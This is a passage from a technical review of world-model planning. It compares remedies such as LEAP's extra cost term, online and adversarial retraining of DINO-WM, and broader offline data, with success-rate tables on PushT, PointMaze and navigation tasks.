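*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (LEAP, September 2026) starts from an example on PushT. CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of the expert's own actions, but its largest command was 2.32 times as large as the expert's. LEAP keeps LeWorldModel frozen and adds a second cost. A small network translates predicted latent states into a numerical description of the scene, such as positions, and LEAP compares this with a description of the goal:

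$$E(a)=\|\hat z_{t+H}-z_{\text{goal}}\|^2+10\cdot\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{k=H-1}^{H}\|\hat y_{t+k}-y_{\text{goal}}\|^2 .$$

Here $\hat y$ is the description of a predicted state and $D$ is the number of values in it. The second term covers the last two predicted states, so a plan that passes through the goal at the final moment scores worse than one that stays there.

LEAP also changes the search. Another network, trained to imitate the expert, proposes a plan for the given goal. A gradient method refines the plan in ten iterations, and LEAP clips the result to the permitted range of commands. Over 100 trials per task with goals 25 steps away, the success rates in percent were:

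| Planner | PushT | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM over raw actions | 88 | 62 | 75 | 85 | 77.5 |
| LEAP | 90 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 94.8 |

Most of this gain comes from LEAP's proposal and gradient search. In a separate test with 50 trials per task, CEM averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the second cost 91.0%, and full LEAP 96.5%. The second cost therefore adds only 5.5 of the 19.5 points. The proposal contains part of the solution, as PRISM's Gaussian does, and ten iterations may leave the plan close to the proposal. The benefit of the second cost also depended on its weight. With weights of 1 and 3 instead of 10, the average fell to 88.5% and 89.0%, below the 91.0% without the second cost.

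The second term addresses a score that confuses different scenes, a problem Zhang and Li found on PushT. It offers little protection against a wrong prediction, because both terms use the same predicted latent states. If the model wrongly predicts that the arm has moved the cube, the description will also put the cube in the new place. The paper says that neither term guarantees that a plan stays within the support of the data. LEAP also needs a numerical description of the goal, which a photograph alone doesn't supply.

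### Retraining the model

Penalties leave the model unchanged. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (December 2025), Parthasarathy, Kalra, Agrawal and colleagues instead tried two ways of retraining DINO-WM to improve gradient-based planning over raw actions.

The first, online world modelling, collects the planner's own mistakes:

1. Take the start and end of a recorded trajectory.
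2. Plan between them with gradients, using the current model.
3. Execute the planned actions in the simulator and encode the states that really follow.
4. Add the result to a new training set, train the model on it, and repeat.

PlaNet did something similar when it learned from its own episodes. This approach needs a simulator, or a robot that can safely carry out bad plans. The simulator can also be slow. For the Wall task, 25 steps took 4.5 seconds in the simulator and 0.03 seconds in the model.

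The second way, adversarial world modelling, needs only the recordings. For each recorded step, it looks for small changes to the latent state and the action that make the model's prediction as bad as possible, and trains the model on the changed inputs:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Fixed limits keep $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ small. Finding the worst changes exactly would be slow, so Parthasarathy and colleagues start from a random change and take one step in the direction that increases the error.

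The target $z_{t+1}$ is still the recorded next state, even though the action has changed. The model therefore learns that small changes to the input should have small effects, rather than what the altered action would do. This removes sharp false dips in the predicted cost near the recordings, but it can't correct predictions for actions far from them. If a tiny change in the action does matter, as when a pusher barely touches a block, the training target is slightly wrong.

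The table gives success rates in percent with replanning, for goals 25 steps away. The gradient planner uses the Adam optimiser.

| Task | Gradient: original | Gradient: online | Gradient: adversarial | CEM: original | CEM: online | CEM: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 94 | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 94 | 82 | 90 | 94 |

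Adversarial retraining brought the gradient planner to the level of CEM. Training on the planner's own trajectories corrects the very errors the planner exploits, but it helped the gradient planner only on PointMaze. That is surprising if exploited errors were the main obstacle. The bigger problem may have been that the gradient planner got stuck on a rugged cost surface. Parthasarathy and colleagues plotted the predicted cost for PushT and found that it was smoother after adversarial retraining, with a wider valley around the best plan.

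Retraining can also make planning worse. When the robot executed a single plan without replanning, CEM's success on PointMaze fell from 90% to 62% after online retraining. In a task of pushing about a hundred particles into a shape, adversarial retraining improved the gradient planner's final distance from 0.30 to 0.24 but worsened CEM's from 0.22 to 0.28.

### Data that cover the actions

If the recordings contain every kind of action in every kind of state, the planner has few unfamiliar actions to find. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 23 datasets for two navigation tasks to test how much this helps. They compared PLDM, which plans over raw actions in a model with latent states, with five methods that learn a policy. PLDM planned with MPPI and scored each action sequence by its distance to the goal, summed over all predicted steps.

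In the first task, an agent has to cross from one room to another through a door. Each action is a displacement, given as two numbers. The table shows success rates in percent after training on three million steps.

| Method | Good recordings | No recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
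| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |

PLDM performed worst of the six methods when the recordings were good, but better than most when they were poor. With only a few thousand steps of data, it succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method. It also did well with recordings of purely random movement. HILP, which learns to move in any chosen direction through a latent space, did well with random movement too, but needed more data.

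The second task involved mazes with changing layouts. The recordings again came from random actions, in 5 to 40 layouts, and the methods were tested on unseen layouts. PLDM did best, even with only five training layouts, while the policies mostly failed. All six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time when the layout stayed the same, so the new walls caused the difference. A dynamics model only has to learn how the ball moves and what happens when it hits a wall, whereas a policy has to learn where to go, which depends on the whole maze. PLDM was much slower, however, taking 13.4 seconds per episode in the two-room task compared with 0.12 for GCIQL.

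None of the five rivals plans over latent actions, so the study supports planning rather than learned policies but doesn't settle which variables to search over. It does show that raw actions can be good enough when each action has only two numbers, random behaviour covers nearly all possible actions, the same action has a similar effect in most places, and the planner replans every few steps. A decoder trained on such recordings would exclude almost no actions.

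These conditions don't hold for a quadruped such as Park and Levine's simulated ant, where planners over raw actions failed even with exploratory data. Sobal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to physical robots.

### How the remedies compare with codes

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble penalty | score | several networks, a tuned weight | the networks share an error |
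| Pruning | candidates | an ensemble, a threshold | most candidates are bad |
| Novelty detection | score | an autoencoder for states | a wrong prediction looks familiar |
| LEAP | score and starting plan | expert actions, a numerical goal | both costs use the same wrong prediction |
| Online retraining | model and data | a simulator or robot | the next search finds other errors |
| Adversarial retraining | model | recordings only | errors lie far from the recordings |
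| Broader data | data and model | varied exploration | random behaviour is useless or dangerous |
| Latent actions | search variable | a decoder suited to the state | the codes exclude the best plan |

These remedies change different parts of the system, so a planner can combine them. For the more complex bodies, for example, PMA needed a disagreement penalty in addition to its codes.

Of these alternatives, only the ensemble penalty has been tested almost directly against latent actions. Park and Levine tested a raw-action planner with this penalty on PMA's data, and it matched planning over latent actions only on the halfcheetah. The two dynamics models still differed, because one took raw actions as input and the other took latent actions. C-LAP's comparison with MOPO and MOBILE changed the whole model, and its result depended on the task.

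No published work appears to compare pruning, novelty detection, LEAP or either kind of retraining with latent-action search in the same model. Skill-JEPA outperformed a raw-action planner that had neither a penalty nor a retrained model, so the gap may overstate how much codes would add to a planner with such protections.

Most tests of the rival remedies have been easier. LEAP's tests and the main experiments of Parthasarathy and colleagues used goals 25 steps away, close to the distance at which Skill-JEPA's codes had only a small advantage. When Parthasarathy and colleagues tried goals 50 steps away with the gradient planner, adversarial retraining raised success from 70% to 88% on PointMaze, but only from 16% to 26% on PushT.
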